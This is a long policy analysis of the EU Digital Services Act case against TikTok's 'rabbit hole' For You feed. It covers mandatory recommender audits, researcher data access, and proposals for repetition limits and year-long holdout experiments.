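A simple model shows how this could build up. Suppose a tenth of the videos in someone's feed are about sadness, and the person watches those for 20 seconds on average and all others for 10. At each update, the system sets sad videos' share of the feed to their share of the person's viewing time. Sad videos took up 2/11 of that time, so their share of the feed rises from 10% to about 18%. The ratio of sad videos to others doubles at every update.

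| Sad videos as a share of the feed | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched twice as long as others | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |
| Watched 20% longer than others | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 19% | 22% |

The person never asks for a sad video in either row. The model also suggests why TikTok's controls might not work for long. Refreshing the feed returns the share to 10%, but the share then climbs at the same rate as before. If pressing "not interested" halves the ratio once, a person who watches sad videos twice as long undoes that at the next update. Officials similarly told Martin they had found that refreshing helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

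TikTok's actual system is far more complicated than this model, and it might respond less strongly to viewing time or deliberately mix in other subjects. The model makes the accusation plausible, but proving it would require data from real feeds.

### What the Commission wants, and TikTok's answer

The Commission gave four examples of changes to the For You feed:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
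- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the user controls easier to find and use
- test the recommender system regularly

Accounts differ on how far the first change should go. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, describes giving explicit preferences more weight, while Martin describes basing recommendations on them instead of on signals such as viewing time. A feed that still counted likes, shares and comments would fit Chan's description but perhaps not Martin's.

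TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works. It also said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing.

If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its turnover. Ströbele Romero reports that earlier DSA fines were far below the maximum, that the procedure has no fixed deadline, and that the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a penalty. By early December 2026, the Commission had made no final decision on any of the three sets of findings.

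### TikTok's own constraint

TikTok already has a rule against repetition. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting, a technique it now calls dispersion. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows its rules, and says dispersion is meant to prevent a series of such videos.

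TikTok's target is clear, but, as Isola points out, the company never states how much repetition it tolerates. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Nobody outside the company can tell whether that means two sad videos in fifty or thirty in fifty. TikTok could also loosen the limit in a bad quarter without changing its report.

The evidence that the limit works is worse. TikTok rates the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", down from "Medium-High". It based this rating partly on figures for removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video within a minute and still fill someone's feed with permitted ones about loneliness.

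TikTok also gives a single set of scores to a category that includes long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as repetition, so an improvement in one could hide a deterioration in another. TikTok reports how many people use its user controls, but this is little evidence of whether their feeds changed.

A precise public limit could help people get around it, which may explain some of this vagueness. That worry makes sense for spam but is much less convincing here, because a creator who knows that the feed allows ten sad videos in fifty cannot do much with the information.

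### A limit that an outsider could check

A checkable dispersion rule might allow at most 10 videos about sadness, loneliness, mental illness, dieting or body image in any 50 consecutive videos on a user's For You feed. At least 99% of users would have to stay within this limit for the whole month, and no user could ever get more than 20 in 50. The numbers are illustrative, but each part of the rule closes a loophole.

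| Part of the rule | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Five subjects, counted together, with published definitions | Under a separate 20% limit for each subject, the five could fill the entire feed |
| Window | Any 50 consecutive videos | Under a monthly limit of 20%, someone who gets 400 videos a day could see nothing else for six days |
| Maximum share | 10 of the 50 | Under a ban on two similar videos in a row, they could still make up half the feed |
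| Tolerance | 99% of users comply, and nobody gets more than 20 in 50 | Under an average across all users, a small group could have extremely concentrated feeds |

The maximum share matters most for TikTok, because TikTok describes dispersion as avoiding *series* of similar videos. Breaking up a series changes the order of a feed but may do little to change its content. The ceiling is 20 because the two articles apply only from 45 million users, and 1% of that is 450,000 people, who could easily include the users most at risk.

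To check the rule, an auditor would need a sample of feeds and a reliable way to label the videos. If TikTok's software missed a quarter of the relevant videos, a feed it measured at 20% would really contain 27%. People would therefore have to label some videos by hand, as with the diversity scores for news.

This limit is a hard constraint, so no amount of viewing time could override it. In the earlier model, the share of sad videos would stop at 20%, even for someone who watched them for twice as long. It would also keep some videos that people value out of the feed, such as stories of recovery. Applying the limit only to recommendations would reduce this loss, since anyone could still search for the videos or open the accounts that post them.

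### How good is the evidence for rabbit holes?

The Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated TikTok accounts to investigate the feed, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by nooneplannedthis in *The Headline Shook Me*. One account was programmed to engage with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes, 93% of its feed was about sad topics.

This test shows what the system could do at the time. The programmer fixed the account's behaviour in advance, so a taste for sad videos that developed later can't explain the result. But unlike a person, a program doesn't get bored, stop watching or enjoy other videos. It resembles a user in the earlier model who watches sad videos and skips everything else. Almost any system that learns from viewing would soon recommend little but sad videos to such a user. The result also comes from only one of more than 100 accounts, and the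 test appears to predate dispersion.

Real viewing histories avoid the first problem. In March 2023, TikTok staff reviewed the account of a 16-year-old American boy who had died by suicide the year before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that, of the 7,563 videos he received in his last two weeks, 73% followed TikTok's rules but were about themes such as mental health struggles, sadness and breakups, and almost 10% broke the rules. The staff concluded that he had fallen into a "filter bubble". A court has sealed their review, and the public knows of it through Bloomberg's reporting.

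At least one real person's feed became about as concentrated as the test account's. The case can't show how often this happens, because TikTok examined the account only after a journalist asked about the user's death. It also can't separate the effect of the feed from that of his mood. Many of his searches were about sport and comedy, but he had also searched for songs about loneliness, and someone in distress may seek out such videos regardless of the ranking.

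The Commission has more data, but has published little of it. Officials told Martin that they obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The boy received about 540 videos a day, so 20,000 is roughly five weeks of viewing at that rate for one person. Whether that is a large sample depends on how many accounts the videos came from and how investigators chose them. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is a fair reason, but for now outsiders can't verify the central finding.

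Viewing histories donated by ordinary users would help fill this gap, especially if they recorded how long people watched each video. Researchers could then count how many people's feeds become concentrated and see whether the system narrows feeds before people's viewing narrows or only in response to it.

Other experiments on real users suggest that people's feeds and moods usually change much less than these cases imply. When the Chinese video platform boosted celebrities' sleep reminders, the mix of subjects in users' feeds shifted only slightly. However, those users got at most one extra clip, whereas the Journal's account kept engaging with the same subject. Facebook's survey found no effect of its 2018 ranking on well-being, and other ranking changes have rarely affected well-being much.

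But these results are averages, and a rabbit hole by definition affects only a minority of users. Suppose a feed seriously harms one user in a hundred, lowering their well-being by half a standard deviation, and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations. The smallest change the Facebook survey could detect was probably about 0.02, so it would have missed this harm. The null results are therefore good evidence against ranking making most people miserable, but weak evidence about the vulnerable users the Commission has in mind.

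The combined evidence makes it very likely that For You can narrow sharply around distressing subjects for some people. It is still unclear how many people this happens to and how much it harms them.

### The experiment TikTok has already run

TikTok probably has the best evidence on whether dispersion works. By early 2022 it had given the new safeguard to 90% of its American users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a holdout group. The boy was in the holdout group. According to Bloomberg's article, staff said the design balanced safety against the ability to measure the safeguard's effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

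TikTok told Bloomberg that this was a routine test of whether safety changes worked as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company in autumn 2026, according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026). In its court filing, TikTok denied that its tests make the platform less safe for users who keep the original version.

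Several conclusions about other platforms depend on holdouts, but TikTok's was much larger than it needed to be. A control group of 100,000 would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. A former member of TikTok's safety staff told Bloomberg that the group was far too big and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. The reviewers recommended reducing it to under 1% of users and limiting each person's time in it to seven days.

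The smaller group is an easy improvement, but slow effects won't show up within the seven-day limit. At Facebook, the benefits of ranking for quality took two years to appear. A week might be long enough to see whether feeds become less repetitive, but not whether people feel better or stay longer. Companies could instead follow a small group of consenting adults for a year and stop early if harm became clear.

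The accounts of TikTok's experiment describe its design but not its results. In a letter published by the US Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company for all the results, including any difference in how much repetitive content the two groups saw. Those figures would be far better evidence for TikTok's "Medium" rating than its counts of removed videos.

### Should a regulator choose the ranking signals?

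The Commission is asking TikTok to stop using viewing time, which would mean setting one of the weights in the ranking score to zero. Regulators have seldom intervened so directly in a ranking formula, and officials told Martin that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

There is a decent case for it. Users can choose whether to like a video, but they can't watch one without producing viewing time. The Commission also says that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a person's choice to see less of something, and that softer measures haven't worked. A rule about signals applies equally to videos on any subject, whether dieting or football, while a limit like the one above requires someone to list lawful subjects that people should see less of. Anyone who worries about governments steering speech therefore has reason to prefer the rule about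 signals.

It could still miss the problem, because a feed based entirely on deliberate choices such as likes could narrow in much the same way. The Commission's own account of the mechanism includes likes, and a distressed person may like sad videos as well as watch them. On the last day of his life, the boy in TikTok's review marked videos alluding to suicide as favourites. Problems with body image also don't always start with the viewer. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports on internal documents indicating that the app prioritises beautiful people.

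Viewing time is also hard to define. If TikTok may not count seconds, it might count whether a person finished a video, replayed it or swiped past it, and each of these gives almost the same information. A ban wide enough to cover them all would leave the system with little to learn from, because most people rarely press a button, and the feed would depend heavily on the minority who do. In the earlier model of good and bad weights, the best weight for a signal with some useful information is seldom exactly zero. Viewing time may be a poor guide to whether someone wants more videos about weight loss but a good guide to whether they want more about cookery.

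Outsiders could at least test whether TikTok was complying with such a ban. They could create pairs of accounts that like and follow the same things, then have one account in each pair linger on dieting videos while the other swipes past them. If the two feeds kept diverging by more than chance would explain, TikTok would still be using viewing time or something close to it.

The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, would set a weaker rule for children. Platforms could not rely *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to them. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. If the rule is read literally, a company could comply by adding a quality score with a weight of 0.001. Facebook already combines survey and quality signals with engagement, which carries the most weight in its ranking, so the rule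 might change nothing there.

The draft KIDS Act has more than 40 articles, including mandatory design rules for social networks, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes it as another layer on a dense set of rules, since Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms to protect minors. A fixed list of permitted signals would add to the regulatory burden and could quickly go out of date, as X's reaction weights did.

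Limiting how much content on certain subjects users receive seems a better first step than banning viewing time as a ranking signal. TikTok would propose the subjects and the limits, the Commission would accept or reject them, and engineers could choose how to meet them. TikTok has already decided that some subjects become harmful through repetition, so the Commission would have a starting point for the list. The Commission could also require that "not interested" last until the user changes it, which would make an explicit choice outrank viewing time without banning the signal for everyone. If TikTok kept missing the limits, the Commission would have much stronger grounds for banning the use of viewing time.

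## What the EU's mandatory audits of recommender systems check

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay an outside firm to audit their compliance at least once a year. TikTok, for example, must pay for such an audit, although it decides for itself how much repetition its feed may contain. The auditor checks all the Act's duties for these companies, from publishing contact details to reducing systemic risks, along with any EU codes of conduct they have signed. Recommender systems are a small part of the audit.

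Each company picks its own auditor. Article 37 bars firms that sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten consecutive years, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and answer its questions.

For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to set out how it will make them or why it won't. One negative opinion makes the overall verdict negative. The company must publish the audit report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential information.

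### Two years of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the spread of opinions on individual obligations in the first two rounds.

| Opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall verdicts look much worse, with 19 of 23 negative in 2025. One failure is enough for a negative verdict, and a platform with several dozen obligations will usually fail at least one.

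Between 13% and 25% of the audit opinions on each part of Articles 27 and 38, which cover recommender systems, were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, still found that many companies gave too little detail about how they weight different signals.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because companies had a year to write missing policies and set up procedures. But the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion, so the share of negative opinions can also fall if auditors withhold opinions that would have been negative.

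FTI Consulting (2024) audited X's first year under the DSA. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025), FTI was the only first-year auditor to give negative opinions on compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the company and might reach different conclusions. X then hired another firm, BDO.

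BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditors haven't seen. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations, including those on systemic risk. FTI's earlier negative opinions were therefore no longer in the count of negative opinions, although BDO had not found that X had fixed the problems.

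Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require a change of auditor, which is not suspicious in itself. A bigger problem is that auditors withhold their opinions on the obligations where the Commission already suspects a breach. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) presents FTI's report as proof that an auditor can give an opinion on such obligations anyway.

The withheld opinions also make the overall verdicts hard to compare. BDO gave X a negative verdict because it could not test those ten obligations, even though every opinion it gave was positive or positive with comments. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall verdict.

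### X's recommender audit, step by step

BDO checked four obligations on recommender systems for the period from August 2024 to June 2025:

1. **Explaining the main parameters in plain language (Article 27(1)).** BDO asked X about this, found a link in the terms of service to a page on recommender systems, and judged the text plain and intelligible.
2. **Stating the most important criteria and why they matter (Article 27(2)).** BDO asked X again and checked that its documentation included both.
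3. **Letting users switch between options (Article 27(3)).** BDO read the documentation, opened the home page and saw the "For You" and "Following" tabs.
4. **Offering an option without profiling (Article 38).** BDO asked X, inspected two items whose names X removed from the public version, and concluded that every recommender system had such an option.

All four opinions were positive, and BDO recommended no changes.

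These steps establish that X had published an explanation and provided a second tab. The published procedure does not include comparing the explanation with the live ranking. For the second obligation, BDO could have asked for the weights then in use for each predicted reaction and checked whether the stated criteria were the most important. For the fourth, it could have set up two accounts that followed the same people but liked different posts. If the "Following" feed used no profiling, it should have shown both accounts the same posts in the same order.

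The audit was also easier for X to pass because X's management was responsible for interpreting the obligations and developing any benchmarks needed to test them. The law does not define "main parameters" precisely, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms interpret the term differently, while X and YouTube leave its meaning open.

Article 37 is one of the obligations that auditors check, so BDO had to decide whether X had hired an independent auditor, and it concluded that X had.

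### How auditors tested the same three rules

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested three rules in the first-year audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The comparison is based on about 180 pages covering August 2023 to June 2024.

| Rule | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose how the feed ranks items | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
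| No ads based on profiling for minors | Said that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Left age detection unexamined because of the Commission's investigation |
| No ads based on profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

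The tests differed even when the same firm ran them. EY looked at what YouTube recommended, but for Facebook and Instagram it checked only whether users could find the setting. None of the three advertising tests would detect an algorithm that inferred someone's illness from the videos they watched and chose ads accordingly. The experiments with job ads on Facebook showed that delivery software can sort people in ways the advertiser did not request.

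TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it could not get enough evidence, while YouTube passed on the basis of claims unsupported by published figures. This gives auditors a reason to hide their doubts. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes might describe better tests. The same pattern appears in influencer marketing, though, where DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors found all eight platforms in its comparison compliant despite interpreting the rule differently.

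EY found the choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible". In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that it was not in several parts of the two apps, which gives reason to doubt EY's finding, though Meta may have changed the apps since the audit. BDO's finding on X's feed options is identical to EY's sentence about Facebook except for the name of the service.

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. In their example, software runs accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests, such as gaming or fitness. It uses each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days and counts the ads that match the account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not get significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

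This comparison would sometimes give the wrong answer. A platform where 40% of adults' ads and 20% of minors' ads matched their interests could pass, although the law bans profiled ads for minors completely. A platform that profiled nobody would fail, because both age groups would get the same ads. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If minors' accounts that watch gaming videos get more gaming ads than those that watch fitness videos, even when the ads appear next to the same videos, the platform is using their behaviour to choose ads.

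### Four ways to check a ranking

Auditors and researchers can look at a ranking in four main ways.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | How a company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and code | Which rules the company has written | What the model has learned and what people see | Run a different version, or keep a decisive setting private |
| Test accounts | That changing one thing, such as age or viewing time, changes the feed | How often this happens to real people | Recognise the accounts and give them a cleaner feed |
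| Data donated by users | What some real people saw | Why they saw it, and what non-donors saw | Make records difficult to export, or leave out important details |
| Experiments inside the platform | How a ranking change affects behaviour and feelings | Effects that reach both groups | Neglect the comparison group's version, or publish only good results |

Documents can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. A study that Solarova and colleagues cite found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have misunderstood the ranking. Code is more precise, but in X's published code, a setting that X keeps private can determine whether a rule has any effect.

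Test accounts avoid this problem because the auditor controls their behaviour and sees the result. No real teenager has to be exposed to harmful videos, and the company does not have to cooperate. However, the accounts usually follow simple scripts, and even the length of a session can change the findings. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are often hard to replicate and that researchers have to build new software for each platform. Paying people to operate some of the accounts would make the tests more realistic and harder to detect.

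Donated data are better for finding out how common a problem is. In the earlier example, 99% of users must see no more than 10 videos on distressing subjects in any 50. If 300 randomly chosen users donated their viewing histories and none had exceeded the limit, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all users had, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. This calculation doesn't hold for volunteers, because they aren't chosen at random, and a teenager whose feed is full of videos about self-harm may be especially unwilling to share it. Researchers can record feeds with a browser extension, but this is harder on phones.

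Only an experiment can separate the effect of a feed from the effect of the user's mood. Outside researchers can sometimes run one, but the company can include far more people and compare versions of the ranking that nobody else can build. A thorough investigation of TikTok's rabbit holes would use test accounts to find out what makes a feed narrow, viewing histories donated by users to count the people affected, and an experiment to test whether limiting repetition helps them.

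### What researchers can get under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and researchers their own access to data. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and can require a company to explain how it designs and tests its recommender systems. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data to study systemic risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. Under Article 40(12), companies must also give researchers access to public data.

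A company has 15 days to request changes to a vetted researcher's application for data if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, after the second round of audits had ended. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission has since opened an online portal for applications, and the 2025–2026 audits will cover the new rules.

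Giving vetted researchers access to company data could greatly improve checks on rankings. A researcher could presumably request the results of experiments in which a company tested safeguards on European users, since these bear directly on whether the safeguards work. The company could object that the results are a trade secret, and the regulator would have to decide.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision against a company for breaking the DSA. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers effective access to public data, and the others concerned paid blue checkmarks and the archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). Earlier that autumn, the Commission had also issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data at TikTok (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission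 accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

The auditors gave no warning of the breach. In the 2025 round, none of them gave any platform a negative opinion on Article 40, and BDO withheld its opinion on X's access to public data because of the investigation. According to the European Commission's decision (2026), X's defence of its advertising archive included an argument about the conclusions of its independent audit, but the Commission still found a breach. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission officially published the 181-page decision in May 2026, months after a US congressional committee released it.

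### The risk assessment that the Commission would not release

In September 2023, a journalist asked the European Commission for X's first assessment of its systemic risks, which the Commission had received 12 days earlier. The Commission refused, and the journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) describes the dispute.

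The Commission argued that it could presume, without examining the report line by line, that releasing it would harm X's commercial interests and the investigation. It later added that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the DSA requires companies to publish these reports even during an investigation, and allows them to do so before the audit ends. The Commission had also published details of its own investigation during the audit.

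The reasons that often justify secrecy in investigations seem weak here, because X wrote the assessment and releasing it would not have told X anything new about the Commission's evidence. A closer review could still have protected real business secrets.

X published a redacted version of its risk report on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission received the report. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission consider each redaction, but it declined and said that checking a platform's compliance was a private interest. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), Anjinho disagreed and confirmed a finding of maladministration. She argued that openness is even more important when a platform withholds data from researchers, as the Commission had found X did. Her findings are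 not legally binding, as MLex reported in *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026), so the redacted passages can stay secret.

### A proposal for year-long experiments

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check: every platform would have to keep a random holdout group on an unchanged version of its product for at least 12 months, and start a new group each year. The experts, whom the Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together, wrote their main recommendations with US law in mind.

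The company would compare the holdout with everyone else on three kinds of measure:

- how many people still use the platform daily after one, six and 12 months
- what users report about their experiences in surveys or interviews
- measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being and conflict

The company would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment every year. Moehring and colleagues expect publication to change companies' goals, because a company whose changes raised clicks but made people unhappy would have to report both effects.

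A company could cheat by neglecting the old version of the feed shown to the holdout group. For example, if it stopped retraining that version's models on new posts, the old feed would get steadily worse and the current one would look better by comparison. The auditor would therefore need to inspect both systems and check that the two groups contained similar people, not just confirm that the company had a written holdout policy.

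A holdout would require engineers to maintain an old version of the product alongside the new one, and some users would miss a year of improvements. Detecting a difference in well-being of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 survey answers from each group. If one person in twenty replied, the holdout would need 800,000 people, or just under 2% of a platform with 45 million users. The largest companies have the resources for this, and many already run holdouts, some for several years. It would be much harder to justify for a small platform.

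A holdout is worse for users when it withholds safety improvements from them. Moehring and colleagues would let companies give both groups any change made specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, as long as it did not increase engagement or revenue. That exception might have protected the people whom TikTok left without its safeguard against repetitive videos. But if both groups get a safeguard, the holdout can't measure whether it works, so a company would need a shorter and more carefully supervised test.

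Companies may not want competitors and investors to know that a year's work made users less satisfied. The proposal protects some business secrets by letting companies publish results without describing their product changes, but this makes the results harder to interpret. If a new messaging tool raised satisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations and a new ranking lowered it by 0.02, the company would report a gain of 0.01, and nobody outside would learn that the ranking had lowered satisfaction. A separate holdout for ranking changes would solve this but cost more.

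The comparison also uses the company's feed at the start of the year as its baseline. If that feed already encouraged compulsive use and the company changed nothing, both groups would be equally badly off and the experiment would find no difference. Twitter's long-running holdout was more informative about ranking because its members stayed on a chronological feed. Twelve months may also be too short, since the benefits of Facebook's quality signals took two years to appear.

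Harm that spreads between users is the most serious objection, because better auditing would not fix it. Suppose a new ranking rewards hostile posts, and publishers respond by writing more of them. Hostile posts rise from 10% to 15% of the feeds of the holdout group, which keeps the old ranking, and to 16% of everyone else's. The experiment would show an increase of one percentage point, although the new ranking caused an increase of six. Facebook's tests of its 2018 weights had this weakness.

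A platform could reduce the problem by keeping whole countries, rather than individual users, on the old ranking. Publishers who write mainly for readers in those countries would then have no reason to adapt to the new ranking. But with only a few countries to compare, an election or a war in one of them could easily hide the new ranking's effect.
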